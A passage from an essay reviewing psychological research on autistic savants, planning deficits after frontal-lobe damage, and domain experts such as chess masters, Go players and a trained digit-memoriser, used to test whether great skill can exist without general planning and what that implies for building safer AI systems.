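In 1998, Mike Anderson, Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin published a study of an autistic man who barely spoke but could tell whether a number was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. Nobody could memorise the answer for every number, so they compared the pattern of his response times with the patterns different methods would produce. His times fitted a method named after the ancient Greek scholar Eratosthenes, in which one tries dividing the number by each prime in turn, up to its square root. To test 211, one need only try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, since 17 × 17 is larger than 211. None of them divides it, so 211 is prime. Testing 213 takes only two steps, because it is divisible by 3. Primes and numbers with only large factors should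 therefore take longest.

This man was applying an abstract procedure to numbers he had probably never seen, which is a more general ability than recalling dates. But he did not have to choose the problem, or notice that an approach had failed and look for another. The procedure specified each step and when to stop, whereas working mathematicians rarely have such a procedure to follow.

*The Mind of a Savant* (1995), by the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli, describes Christopher, who could not live independently and did badly on most non-verbal tests. He could read, write or converse in more than fifteen languages, though he knew some of them only a little. He picked up new languages quickly, including Berber, which Smith and Tsimpli chose because it was unfamiliar to him.

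Smith and Tsimpli also taught Christopher an invented language, Epun, which mixed ordinary rules with rules that no human language seems to have. One of the unnatural rules made a sentence negative by changing only its word order, with no word for "not". University students coped with this better than he did, apparently by treating it as a puzzle. Another rule attached an emphasis marker to the third word of a sentence, whatever that word was, and neither Christopher nor the students worked it out. His gift thus seems to have been for natural languages rather than for finding rules in general.

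Smith and Tsimpli took Christopher as evidence that the mind has a language faculty separate from general intelligence. His case supports some separation, but less than their interpretation suggests. His verbal test scores were close to average, so he had ordinary ability in the area where he excelled. He was also much better at words and word endings than at unfamiliar sentence structures, where he tended to fall back on English. When he translated a passage, he often went word by word and lost the overall meaning, which a professional translator has to convey.

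### Detail, raw information and obsession

Mottron and other researchers trace savant skills to a way of perceiving that favours detail. Many autistic people notice small differences and local patterns that others miss, which may make it easier for them to find regularities in music, numbers or calendars. A version of this account called "veridical mapping" adds that savants are unusually good at matching one structure to another. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes a savant called FC, who explained that he thinks of the week as seven musical notes, with C for Monday and D for Tuesday. He named the correct weekday for 18 of 20 dates.

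Meilleur and colleagues found perceptual strengths in 57.5% of autistic participants, compared with 13.2% of the other participants. They tested how small a difference in pitch people could hear and how quickly people could copy a pattern with coloured blocks. They counted a score on either task as a strength if it was at least one standard deviation above the person's own general level.

The link between these strengths and savant skills is much less clear. Autistic people with a talent for drawing were no more likely to excel with the blocks. Those with a musical talent were more likely to have sharp pitch perception, but the difference was not statistically significant in a group of about 40 people, though a larger study might confirm it.

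Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, proposes that everyone has savant skills but cannot normally access them. He argues that the brain takes in a great deal of raw detail but suppresses awareness of it once a concept has formed, so most people see "a dog" where an artist needs to see lines and shading. Savants, he argues, have "privileged access" to the detail because this suppression fails. He cites people who acquired artistic or musical skills after dementia or injury in the left temporal lobe.

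Snyder and his colleagues tried to produce the effect in healthy volunteers. They used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, a region behind the temple that helps people understand concepts. Four of 11 volunteers changed their drawing style, and two of those four also got better at spotting repeated words in familiar proverbs. In another experiment, 12 volunteers estimated how many items, between 50 and 150, had appeared on a screen for a second and a half. Ten became more accurate immediately after the pulses. Eight of those ten were less accurate again an hour later, and none of the eight showed this rise and fall after a sham treatment.

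These experiments are small, and Snyder calls the evidence preliminary and asks independent researchers to replicate it. A change in drawing style also falls far short of the skill Wiltshire shows in his cityscapes. The theory is most plausible for perception, where the raw detail may be present in every brain. It explains calendar skills poorly, because no brain contains the weekday of a date in 1993 until the person has learned it or worked it out. DG learned the weekdays for 1993 during the months when Kennedy and Squire were testing him.

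Savants' own accounts of their methods also need checking. Snyder has called Daniel Tammet, a savant who can talk about how his mind works, a "Rosetta stone". *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism*, a sceptical article on mental athletes, bases its discussion of Tammet on a timing test by Ronald Doerfler. Tammet had recited the decimals of 13 divided by 97. Every fraction with a denominator of 97 repeats the same cycle of 96 digits from a different starting point, so a performer can memorise the cycle in chunks. Doerfler predicted pauses between the chunks and found them. He concluded that Tammet was much more likely to have used a standard memory technique than the landscapes of coloured numbers he describes.

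If ordinary methods are enough, we still need to explain why savants put in so much work. Happé and Vital proposed that autistic people who pay less attention to the social world have more time and mental capacity for other things. Julia Simner and colleagues proposed that savants rehearse because they are obsessive. Hughes and colleagues, including Simner, tested these ideas by using online questionnaires to compare 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them, and 31 people who were neither autistic nor savants.

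Compared with the other autistic adults, the savants reported greater sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations, a stronger drive to analyse systems, and more technical and spatial interests. They also scored higher on one of four obsessional scales, which covers worries and the need to get things "just right". Their social and communication skills were no worse, which counts against Happé and Vital's proposal. They did not report more attention to detail, although the data were too weak to rule out a difference.

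In a second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants who did not already have the skill, 10 other autistic adults and 35 non-autistic people who were not savants. Training and testing took about 35 minutes and covered only the year 2015. The participants learned which months share a pattern, how the weekday shifts between other months, and that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th always fall on the same weekday. They then answered 40 questions, of which guessing would get 14% right. The non-autistic participants got about 77% right, the savants 74% and the other autistic adults 58%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

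The savants were slower, taking nearly 18 seconds per question when the previous answer gave them no help, against about 12 in each of the other groups. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, which would fit an obsessive need to get things right. But they would also have been slower if they found the task harder, and a group of 13 is too small to show which explanation is correct.

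The 35-minute lesson is the most useful result in this literature for the argument about machines. It shows that an ordinary adult can begin to do in an afternoon something that looks like a gift, and that savants have no obvious head start. This supports the earlier suggestion that naming weekdays takes a lot of practice but little general ability. The people taught this way did not match Donny, since the lesson covered only one year and they took over ten seconds to answer. The researchers also excluded six people who scored below chance, which raised the averages a little.

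The evidence for obsessive practice is indirect. Hughes and colleagues measured traits rather than hours of practice, and relied on people's own judgement that they had an exceptional skill. Practice also doesn't explain why savants choose a particular skill. DG tired of calendars and began memorising American highway maps, so he seems to have been interested in orderly information more than in dates. The explanations can be combined. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that autistic children with savant skills had much better working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) than those without. It proposes that obsession, focused attention, working memory and analytical skill together help savants find patterns.

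### Skills missing from the list, and prodigies

The literature does not describe savants who are gifted managers, negotiators, generals or experimental scientists. Nobody seems to have reported a person who could direct a research programme but could not run a household. The recorded skills mostly involve stable material, clear rules or models to copy, and quick feedback. A musician can hear a wrong note at once, and a person who names the weekday for a date can check it against a calendar, but a research programme may go wrong for years before anybody finds out.

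The gap partly reflects what researchers asked. The diagnostic interview behind several of the prevalence estimates covers six kinds of skill, so parents could not use it to report others, such as negotiation. But surveys with open questions have produced nearly the same list, plus computing and general knowledge. A person who planned superbly would also probably manage daily life too well to be called a savant. Even so, defenders of the argument from savants would most like to show that a great achievement does not require long-term planning on unfamiliar problems, and no known savant has achieved anything that usually requires it.

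Some of the skills closest to science occur in people with no general impairment. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* mentions two distinguished mathematicians, A. C. Aitken and John Conway, who were also calendar calculators, and suggests that such people are rare mainly because few others are interested in calendar calculation.

Child prodigies reach an adult professional standard before adolescence. Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach (2012) gave eight of them a standard intelligence test. Their IQs ranged from 108 to 147, with an average of about 128, and all eight scored in the top 1% for working memory. They also reported more attention to detail than most people do, and three had a diagnosis of autism. Eight children who came to a researcher's notice through their fame cannot represent all prodigies. But they share savants' attention to detail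 and often their intense interests, while also having above-average general intelligence. Unlike adults who train themselves to recall long lists of digits, they showed exceptional memory on a general test, not only for material they had practised.

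## Planning in savants and in people with frontal-lobe damage

Premise 1 of the argument from savants requires people who combine exceptional competence with limited general planning, so it assumes that savants plan badly. Many savants need help with daily life, but not necessarily because they plan badly. Someone may be unable to shop alone because they can't bear the noise of a supermarket or find it very hard to talk to strangers. A low IQ does not establish poor planning either. Intelligence tests ask people to define words, complete patterns and repeat digits, and someone who does badly at these may still organise a day sensibly. Researchers have to test savants' planning to find out whether it is poor.

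Psychologists count planning among the executive functions, control abilities that also include inhibition (holding back a habitual response), switching between tasks, generating options and monitoring one's own actions. They first used the term for what people lose after damage to the frontal lobes, which lie behind the forehead. Some people with such damage plan very badly but still do well on intelligence tests, which makes them a useful comparison for savants.

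### How psychologists test planning

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on the left-hand peg, with the largest disc at the bottom. The task is to rebuild the stack on the right-hand peg in as few moves as possible, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc cannot move across until all the others are on the middle peg, and they must then move again to cover it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

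M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least one move with one disc, three with two discs, seven with three and 15 with four. With three discs, the best first move puts the smallest disc on the right-hand peg, even though it will have to be moved off before the largest disc can go there. Someone who doesn't look ahead has no reason to choose that move.

The Tower of London test uses three coloured beads on pegs of different heights. The person taking it sees a picture of the beads in a new arrangement and has to reproduce it in a set number of moves.

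Both tower tasks test planning on a very small scale. The rules are clear, the whole problem is visible, and most solutions take a minute or two. Someone who knows the trick can even solve the Tower of Hanoi without planning. They move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between they make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. General planning covers unfamiliar situations and long periods, so open-ended tests resemble it more closely.

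Shallice and Burgess used two such tests in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). In the Six Elements Test, a person has 15 minutes to divide between six simple tasks and can switch at any time, subject to a few rules about order and timing. In the Multiple Errands Test, a person goes to a street of shops with a list of errands and a list of rules, and nobody tells them what to do next. They might have to buy a loaf, find out a price and be at a certain spot at a certain time, without entering any shop unless they buy something there. Each errand is easy, but it is hard to order them, watch the time and remember the rules while doing something else.

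The Hotel Task makes the same demands indoors. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) used a version in which a person has 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as making up bills, sorting coins and proofreading. There isn't time to finish them, so the aim is to sample all five, ideally for three minutes each. The person must also press a button to open the hotel's garage doors after six minutes and another to close them after 12, and has to lift a cover to see the clock. The score is the total departure from three minutes per job. Someone who sorts coins for the whole 15 minutes spends 12 minutes too long on that job and three minutes too little on each of the other four, for a score of 24 minutes, or 1,440 seconds.

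### Nine savant artists

Crane, Pring and colleagues (2011) described *Executive functions in savant artists with autism* as the first direct study of executive functions in autistic savants. They tested nine artists, with an average IQ of about 84, whose work an independent examiner judged good enough for entry to art school. They compared the artists with nine autistic adults who had no artistic talent and nine non-autistic adults, most of whom had learning difficulties. They chose both groups to resemble the savants in age, sex and IQ.

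In one test, people had four minutes to draw as many different patterns as they could, without scribbling or drawing real objects. They then repeated this using exactly four lines for each pattern. In the other test, they sorted 48 cards by colour, shape or number. The experimenter told them whether each card was right but not what the rule was, and changed the rule without warning after six correct cards in a row.

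| Group (nine people each) | Patterns drawn | Share of patterns that kept to the rules | Card rules completed, out of six | Card errors, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savant artists | 29.4 | 57% | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| Other autistic adults | 12.3 | 38% | 2.4 | 21.9 |
| Adults with learning difficulties | 27.6 | 57% | 2.9 | 17.4 |

The savants drew more than twice as many patterns as the other autistic adults and followed the rules more often, but did about as well as the adults with learning difficulties. All three groups repeated themselves about equally often, and their card-sorting scores did not differ significantly. Crane and colleagues concluded that the savants' advantage over other autistic adults was limited to drawing, but with only nine people in each group, the card test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

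The savants sorted cards poorly by ordinary standards. Healthy adults in Roca and colleagues' study made about eight errors on 48 cards, and patients with frontal-lobe damage made about 13. The comparison with the savants is rough because Roca and colleagues told people when the rule had changed.

Crane and colleagues' two tests measure fluency (how readily someone produces ideas), perseveration (getting stuck on an old response) and monitoring, but not planning. The only evidence about planning that the researchers discuss comes from watching savants draw, and it is ambiguous. Savant artists rarely erase anything, perhaps because they plan the picture well or because they don't check it. Nadia, an autistic girl who drew brilliantly from the age of three, would start anywhere on the page and often ran off the edge.

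The data came from Nicola Ryder's doctoral research, but the resulting 2003 thesis, *The Creative and Generative Capacity of Savant Artists with Autism*, does not provide the evidence premise 1 needs. None of its six experiments required participants to work out a sequence of steps towards a goal. They covered creative drawing, building objects from loose shapes, finding hidden figures, copying patterns with blocks, and the two tests that Crane and colleagues later published. Ryder suggests that the savants had an autism-related difficulty in generating "appropriate action plans", but offers this as an explanation for other results, such as how few ideas the savants produced outside drawing.

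In *Creativity in savant artists with autism*, Pring, Ryder and colleagues compared what appear to be the same nine savants with nine teenage art students and the two earlier groups. When people had to turn pairs of lines into pictures, the savants added about three details per picture, the art students between six and seven, and the other two groups fewer than one. The savants' pictures were no more original than those of the two groups with similar IQs.

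Another task asked people to combine two, three or four simple shapes into a recognisable object. Judges could recognise 95% of the savants' objects made from two shapes, but only 56% of those made from four. The art students' rate stayed at about 97%. This task is closer to planning than the others because four parts have to fit one idea. But the other autistic adults showed a similar fall, and the students had an average IQ of 114, so the result is weak evidence about savants' planning in particular.

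Single cases don't fill the gap. *A case study of a multiply talented savant* describes GW, an autistic man who draws and calculates calendar dates. Compared with small groups of non-autistic people, he had a thicker cortex in the superior parietal region and a thinner one in several other areas, including parts of the frontal lobes. The thickness of his cortex doesn't show whether he planned badly. L.E., the calendar calculator, may well have planned badly, but his impairments were so broad that his case can't show what someone who plans poorly but has otherwise good abilities could achieve. Hughes and colleagues did not give their larger group of savants a planning test.

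### Tower tests in autistic people

Most of the savants in these studies are autistic, so research on planning in autistic people offers indirect evidence about how savants plan. Panerai, Tasca and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Functions and Adaptive Behaviour in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, gave the Tower of London to 27 autistic children and a comparison group of non-autistic children. They divided both groups into children with typical intelligence, borderline scores and mild intellectual disability. At each level, the autistic children did worse. If that is right, low general ability cannot fully explain their difficulty with planning. But two of the three autistic subgroups had only eight children each, and Panerai and colleagues cite earlier studies that found normal planning in autistic children or linked poor planning to IQ rather than autism.

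Nürnberg and Altgassen (2026), in *Prospective memory and executive functions in adults across the wider autistic spectrum*, found no difference in planning between 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults with similar average scores on a non-verbal reasoning test. They included autistic people with a wide range of abilities because most research leaves out those with an intellectual disability. On the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least seven moves, the autistic adults averaged 11.3 moves and the non-autistic adults averaged 10.9. On the four-disc version, which takes at least 15 moves, the averages were 29.7 and 25.9.

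These averages include only people who finished the puzzle. Six of the autistic adults and four of the others are missing from the three-disc results, and the four-disc results include only 15 autistic adults and 21 others. The test was therefore too hard for many of the people whose planning most needed measuring. Nürnberg and Altgassen urge caution and recommend the Tower of London, which allows smaller steps in difficulty. Their result is weak evidence that autistic adults plan as well as other people.

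Their study also shows that planning and general ability are hard to separate. Among the autistic adults, those with higher non-verbal scores tended to solve the three-disc tower faster, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and time. If savants were slow at the puzzle, a researcher would therefore still have to rule out a general difficulty with reasoning.

The groups did differ on a simpler task in the same study. Participants had to put a coin in a box whenever the experimenter said a particular sentence, which happened four times. The autistic adults remembered 1.7 times on average and the others 3.1. Carrying out a plan depends on remembering to act at the right moment, so a person could solve the tower and still fail to run a household. At the end, however, some participants remembered that they had to put a coin in the box but not which sentence was the signal, so poor memory may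 explain part of the difference.

Even a firm result about autistic people might not apply to savants. The savants in Daniel and Menashe's sample had higher IQs than the other autistic children, and they may differ in planning too.

### High test scores and disorganised lives

The evidence is much better for people who plan badly despite doing well on intelligence tests. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case, a man called EVR, in 1985. According to a review by Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he was prudent and responsible at home and at work until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation left him with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he could not keep a job, went bankrupt after an unwise business venture,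 and could spend hours deciding where to eat.

EVR's knowledge and reasoning survived, but he could not use them reliably enough to earn a living. His case supports one part of the argument from savants by suggesting that much of what intelligence tests measure can survive without good everyday planning, but weakens another by suggesting that a person may achieve little with those abilities alone. Some of his trouble seems to have been in making decisions rather than in ordering steps, so he is not a pure case of lost planning.

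Shallice and Burgess's three patients are a clearer case, because the researchers measured the failure under controlled conditions. All three had head injuries affecting the front of the brain. They scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on various standard tests of frontal-lobe function, so a psychologist who saw only these scores might have judged those two unimpaired. Yet all three had severe difficulty with the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests, typically because they spent too long on one task.

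### Whether the patients had lost fluid intelligence

The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues questioned whether such patients' intelligence had survived. Common IQ tests give a lot of credit for vocabulary and other stored knowledge, which a person can keep after a brain injury. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, depends more on the frontal lobes and is the ability most closely tied to *g*, the general factor in test scores. If patients fail at planning because they have lost fluid intelligence, they are not examples of people with good general intelligence who cannot plan.

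Roca and colleagues, including Duncan, tested this idea with 44 patients who had frontal-lobe damage and 33 healthy people. Reading tests suggested that both groups had once had average IQs of about 110. On a test of fluid intelligence that used geometric puzzles, the patients now averaged 91 and the healthy people 104. The patients also made more errors in card sorting and thought of fewer words beginning with a given letter.

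The researchers then compared the patients with healthy people of the same fluid intelligence. If the patients did no worse, the loss of fluid intelligence could explain their difficulty. For card sorting, the difference almost disappeared. For word fluency, it shrank to just short of statistical significance. On these tests, what looked like damage to a particular executive function may have been a more general loss.

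The Hotel Task gave a different result. In a second experiment, with 21 of the patients and 25 healthy people, the patients departed from the ideal timing by an average of 585 seconds, compared with 319 for the healthy people. This difference remained after Roca and colleagues adjusted for fluid intelligence, as did differences on four other tests, including explaining proverbs and finishing a sentence with a word that made no sense there. Hotel Task scores correlated only weakly with fluid intelligence, at 0.25, although the noise in a single short test would by itself lower the correlation.

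Duncan's explanation works well for card sorting but not for the test that most resembles everyday planning. Other researchers have also questioned parts of it. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients still produced fewer words than healthy people after a similar adjustment. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, Daniel Tranel and colleagues found no link between frontal-lobe damage and lower scores on a pattern-completion test, a common measure of fluid intelligence.

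The location of the damage may explain some of this disagreement. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) studied which injuries lower fluid intelligence. Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified* reports that the impairment was largely confined to patients with damage to the right frontal lobe. A patient with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes might then keep most of their fluid intelligence and still have trouble organising a day.

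Such research also tends to miss the most seriously injured people. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* describes a study that excluded 78 patients, 60 of them because they could not cope with the tests and so had little or no usable data. Most of those 60 had very large frontal injuries. Planning and fluid intelligence may dissociate mainly after moderate damage, while severe damage impairs both.

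### Many ways to plan badly

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, found little sign of a planning system in the brain whose damage would explain failure on the Hotel Task. They gave a nine-minute version of the task, with three jobs, to 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and to 30 healthy people. The patients departed from the ideal timing by 335 seconds on average, and the healthy people by 158. Fluid intelligence did not explain the difference, as in Roca and colleagues' study. But the patients who did worst had injuries in many different places. Roca and colleagues had linked such difficulties to the front of the right frontal lobe. Smith and colleagues could not confirm this, though only 14 of their patients had damage confined to the frontal lobes.

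Smith and colleagues also tested a popular explanation, that patients become so absorbed in one job that they forget the others. They had people repeat one of two simple tasks 4, 6 or 12 times before switching to the other. Patients took about two-thirds of a second longer to switch after 12 repeats than after 4, while healthy people took no longer. But the patients who slowed the most were no worse at the Hotel Task. Smith and colleagues suggest that complex tasks combine so many abilities that damage to any of them can impair performance.

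If they are right, a developer could not make an AI system safe by finding and removing its planning component, at least if the system resembled a brain in this respect. Disrupting planning might be easy, since there are so many ways to do it, but keeping it disrupted would be harder, because a little help can make up for some kinds of damage. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tom Manly and colleagues, in which patients did better on the Hotel Task when an occasional sound prompted them to think about their overall goal, even though their brain damage remained.

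So people can lose everyday planning without a matching loss of measured intelligence, including fluid intelligence. The evidence that planning can be missing in someone with an exceptional skill is much weaker. EVR and the patients of Shallice and Burgess acquired their abilities before they were injured, so savants would be better evidence. But none of these savant studies reports a tower, errands or hotel test. Premise 1 may well be true of some savants' planning, given how much help they need, but researchers have not yet established it.

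A direct study would not be difficult. Researchers could give prodigious savants the Hotel Task and compare them with people of similar fluid intelligence. They could also ask a savant artist to plan a large picture under constraints, or a savant musician to prepare a concert. Crane and colleagues' results suggest that savants might plan better within their own field than outside it. If so, they would have some ability to plan, limited to their skill, rather than a skill that works without planning. An AI system with that profile could still be safer than a general planner, but only if its planning stayed within its field.

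## Experts in one field: practice, memory and general ability

Psychologists have tested experts far more often than savants, in larger groups and with better measures of skill. Much of this research concerns chess, because chess federations rate tournament players on a single numerical scale.

### What a chess master remembers

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think about a position. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead. But masters thought of good moves early, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. Masters also remembered positions much better than weaker players did, and could set up an unfamiliar one again almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

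In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the same pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

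So the master did not have a better memory in general. Short-term memory holds only a few items, and Chase and Simon proposed that a master's items are larger groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A player recognises each chunk as a unit, such as a castled king behind its row of pawns. Someone who can hold five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember 20 or more pieces, while a beginner who sees only separate pieces remembers about four.

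Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They assumed that a player picks up one chunk each time he glances back at the position. Players usually placed the pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk. The master was not recalling whole games. He recognised the game behind four of nine further positions, but he remembered those four hardly better than the other five.

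The experiment had only three players, but its main result has held up well, with some refinements. Later experiments suggest that masters hold fewer and larger chunks than Chase and Simon thought, perhaps three at a time, with up to 15 pieces in one chunk. Simon and Fernand Gobet reviewed later experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that stronger players keep a small advantage even on scrambled boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

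The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. Many of them seem to be tied to particular squares, because players remember real positions less well when they see them mirrored. Knowledge that is weakened by reflecting the board is unlikely to be much use outside chess.

Recognition also lets a master find some moves that a weaker player would have to find by looking ahead. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a machine with great skill and little ability to plan, since enough stored patterns might replace much of the planning. But a master learns those patterns from thousands of similar games, and someone trying to invent a decisive technology has no such collection of examples.

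### Eighty digits and six letters

Experts in other fields also seem to exceed the normal limits of memory. Most adults have a digit span of about seven, meaning that the longest list of digits they can repeat after hearing it once is about seven digits long. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson noted that experts in mental arithmetic often manage two or three times as many, and investigated whether an ordinary person could acquire such a memory through practice.

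Researchers trained Steve Faloon, whose memory and intelligence were average for a student, to recall lists of random digits. An experimenter read him the digits at one per second. If Faloon repeated the list correctly, the next was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. He practised for about an hour a day, several days a week. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that his digit span rose from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

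Faloon was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into race times. He heard 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was close to the world record for the mile. If a group didn't make a plausible time, he turned it into an age or a date. He also arranged the groups in a fixed hierarchy, so that he knew where to look for each one when he recited the list. Later tests showed that race times were not enough on their own. A time such as 35:26 let even expert runners recover only the first two digits reliably, and trained people also noticed other patterns among the digits.

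After Faloon had done this training for three months, the experimenters read him letters instead of digits, and his span fell back to about six consonants. He had learned a way to store digits in long-term memory, but his short-term memory had not changed.

Faloon does not seem to have had a rare gift. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more people with average memories who learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits. They turned digits into historical dates or objects and imagined these at points along a familiar route. However, all three were willing to practise for many weeks, and most people might not be.

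Faloon therefore had an extraordinary memory for digits but an ordinary memory for letters, although the two abilities seem almost identical. His skill consisted of many specific associations and a method for retrieving them, which fits the view of expertise that Kilov uses against the idea that intelligence always does "more with less". A single impressive performance can also be misleading, since an observer who knew only that Faloon could repeat 79 digits would probably expect him to remember at least 20 letters.

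### How much intelligence chess requires

Anders Ericsson, who trained Faloon with Chase, became the best-known defender of the view that practice explains most of expert performance. In 2007, he and two colleagues claimed in the *Harvard Business Review* that expert performance in chess, medicine and similar fields is unrelated to IQ. Ackerman (2013) objected that practice cannot supply everything a field requires. For example, a would-be ballet dancer whose hips do not turn out far enough by about the age of 11 will probably never be good, and trying to force the turnout can injure the knees.

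In *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016), Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants to find out whether chess requires intelligence. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with fluid intelligence, stored knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. In 2018, Burgoyne and colleagues corrected a statistical error, which lowered the average to 0.22. After the correction, only the correlations with fluid intelligence and short-term memory were statistically significant.

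The square of a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other accounts for, so a measure that correlates with chess skill at 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences in skill. Measures of chess knowledge account for much more. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) mentions a study in which one such measure correlated with players' ratings at 0.68, accounting for about 46% of the differences.

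Intelligence also seemed to matter less for stronger players. After the correction, fluid intelligence correlated with skill at 0.33 among players without an official ranking, but only 0.10 among ranked players. Ericsson had predicted this pattern because he thought acquired skills gradually replace general abilities. But the comparison is confounded by age, since nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked players were children. The researchers also measured skill differently, using tournament ratings for ranked players and mostly chess puzzles for the others.

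### Go players and racegoers

Two studies of other experts suggest that some complex skills do not require above-average intelligence. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts*, scanned 17 experts at Go, a board game with far more possible moves per turn than chess. The players were about 17 and had trained for more than 12 years, so most had started at about five. Their average IQ was 93, compared with 101 for 16 people of similar age who knew only the rules, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. An earlier study by the same group found almost the same averages, although some of the players may have taken part in both.

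The Go experts also had about a year less schooling. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points, so the difference in schooling could explain anywhere from a small part of the gap to more than half of it. Even so, the players reached a very high level at a difficult game with intelligence scores in the normal range or a little below average.

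Hambrick and colleagues also describe a larger study of Go, in which Hiromi Masunaga and John Horn tested 263 people, from beginners to professionals. Fluid intelligence correlated at 0.27 with the ability to choose good moves in unfamiliar positions, and this correlation was not clearly weaker among stronger players. Fluid intelligence had almost no correlation with players' official rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that a strong player can steer a real game towards familiar positions, which the test did not allow.

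In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker asked 30 gamblers who had followed harness racing for years to predict from the printed records of past races which horses would have the shortest odds when betting closed. They classed 14 of the men as experts because they picked the favourite in at least nine races out of ten and often got the next two horses right. The experts' average IQ was 100.8 and the other men's was 99.3. Some experts had IQs in the low 80s.

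Each man then compared 50 pairs of invented horses and set odds for them. Ceci and Liker fitted equations to the answers and concluded that the experts used a model with as many as seven interacting variables. For instance, the weight they gave a fast finish depended on other circumstances of the race. Experts with low IQs relied on this kind of reasoning more than non-experts with high IQs, and among the experts its use had almost no correlation with IQ. Ceci and Liker concluded that IQ tests do not measure the ability to reason in complex ways about a familiar subject.

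In 1988, Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry criticised the study's small groups and questioned how reliably it measured skill. When they re-analysed the data, IQ correlated with picking the favourite at 0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the other men. They estimated that more reliable measures would have raised the experts' figure to 0.59. Ceci and Liker defended their conclusion in a reply subtitled "When the critics go fishing". In statistics, fishing means searching through many results for one that suits the argument. The charge has some force, because with only 14 experts, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.7.

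But the same uncertainty weakens the original claim that skill is unrelated to IQ. The equations are open to doubt too, because an equation can fit a person's answers without describing how they reached them. A man who recognises familiar combinations in a horse's record, much as a chess master recognises groups of pieces, might give answers that fit a seven-variable model without weighing seven variables. The average IQs are more persuasive, since the men had ordinary measured intelligence and had still learned to make accurate predictions from complicated information.

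### What happens when researchers study only experts

Studying only experts can make intelligence look less important than it is. Similarly, height greatly affects who becomes a professional basketball player, but taller professionals are not reliably better than shorter ones. Almost all of them are tall, so height can explain little of the difference between them.

Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose that two measures have a correlation of *r* in the whole population, and that a researcher studies a group whose scores on one of them are less spread out. If *u* is the group's standard deviation divided by the population's, the correlation within the group will be

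r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation is 0.5 in the population, and the experts' scores are a third as spread out as everyone's, the correlation among the experts is only 0.19. This calculation assumes that the relationship is the same at every level of skill.

Burgoyne and colleagues warn that restricted range may have affected their results, because the ranked players' ratings had a standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system. But according to the formula for range restriction, this would only reduce a correlation of 0.13 to 0.10, so it does little to explain why the correlation among ranked players is weak. The restriction is much greater relative to everyone who ever learned the rules of chess, most of whom never play in a tournament.

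Selection can hide the effect of ability in a second way. Suppose a player needs 100 points from ability and practice combined to join an elite group. One player gets in with 70 points of ability and 30 of practice, and another with 40 of ability and 60 of practice. Among players who just qualify, those with more ability will have practised less, even if the two are unrelated among players as a whole. Merim Bilalić and colleagues found something like this among young chess players in 2007. In their elite group, children with higher IQs tended to be weaker players (a correlation of −0.51) and had practised less.

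Average scores are less affected by these problems. If a skill required high intelligence, the best performers would have a high average IQ, however weakly IQ and skill were correlated among them.

| Group | People with IQ scores | Average IQ | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
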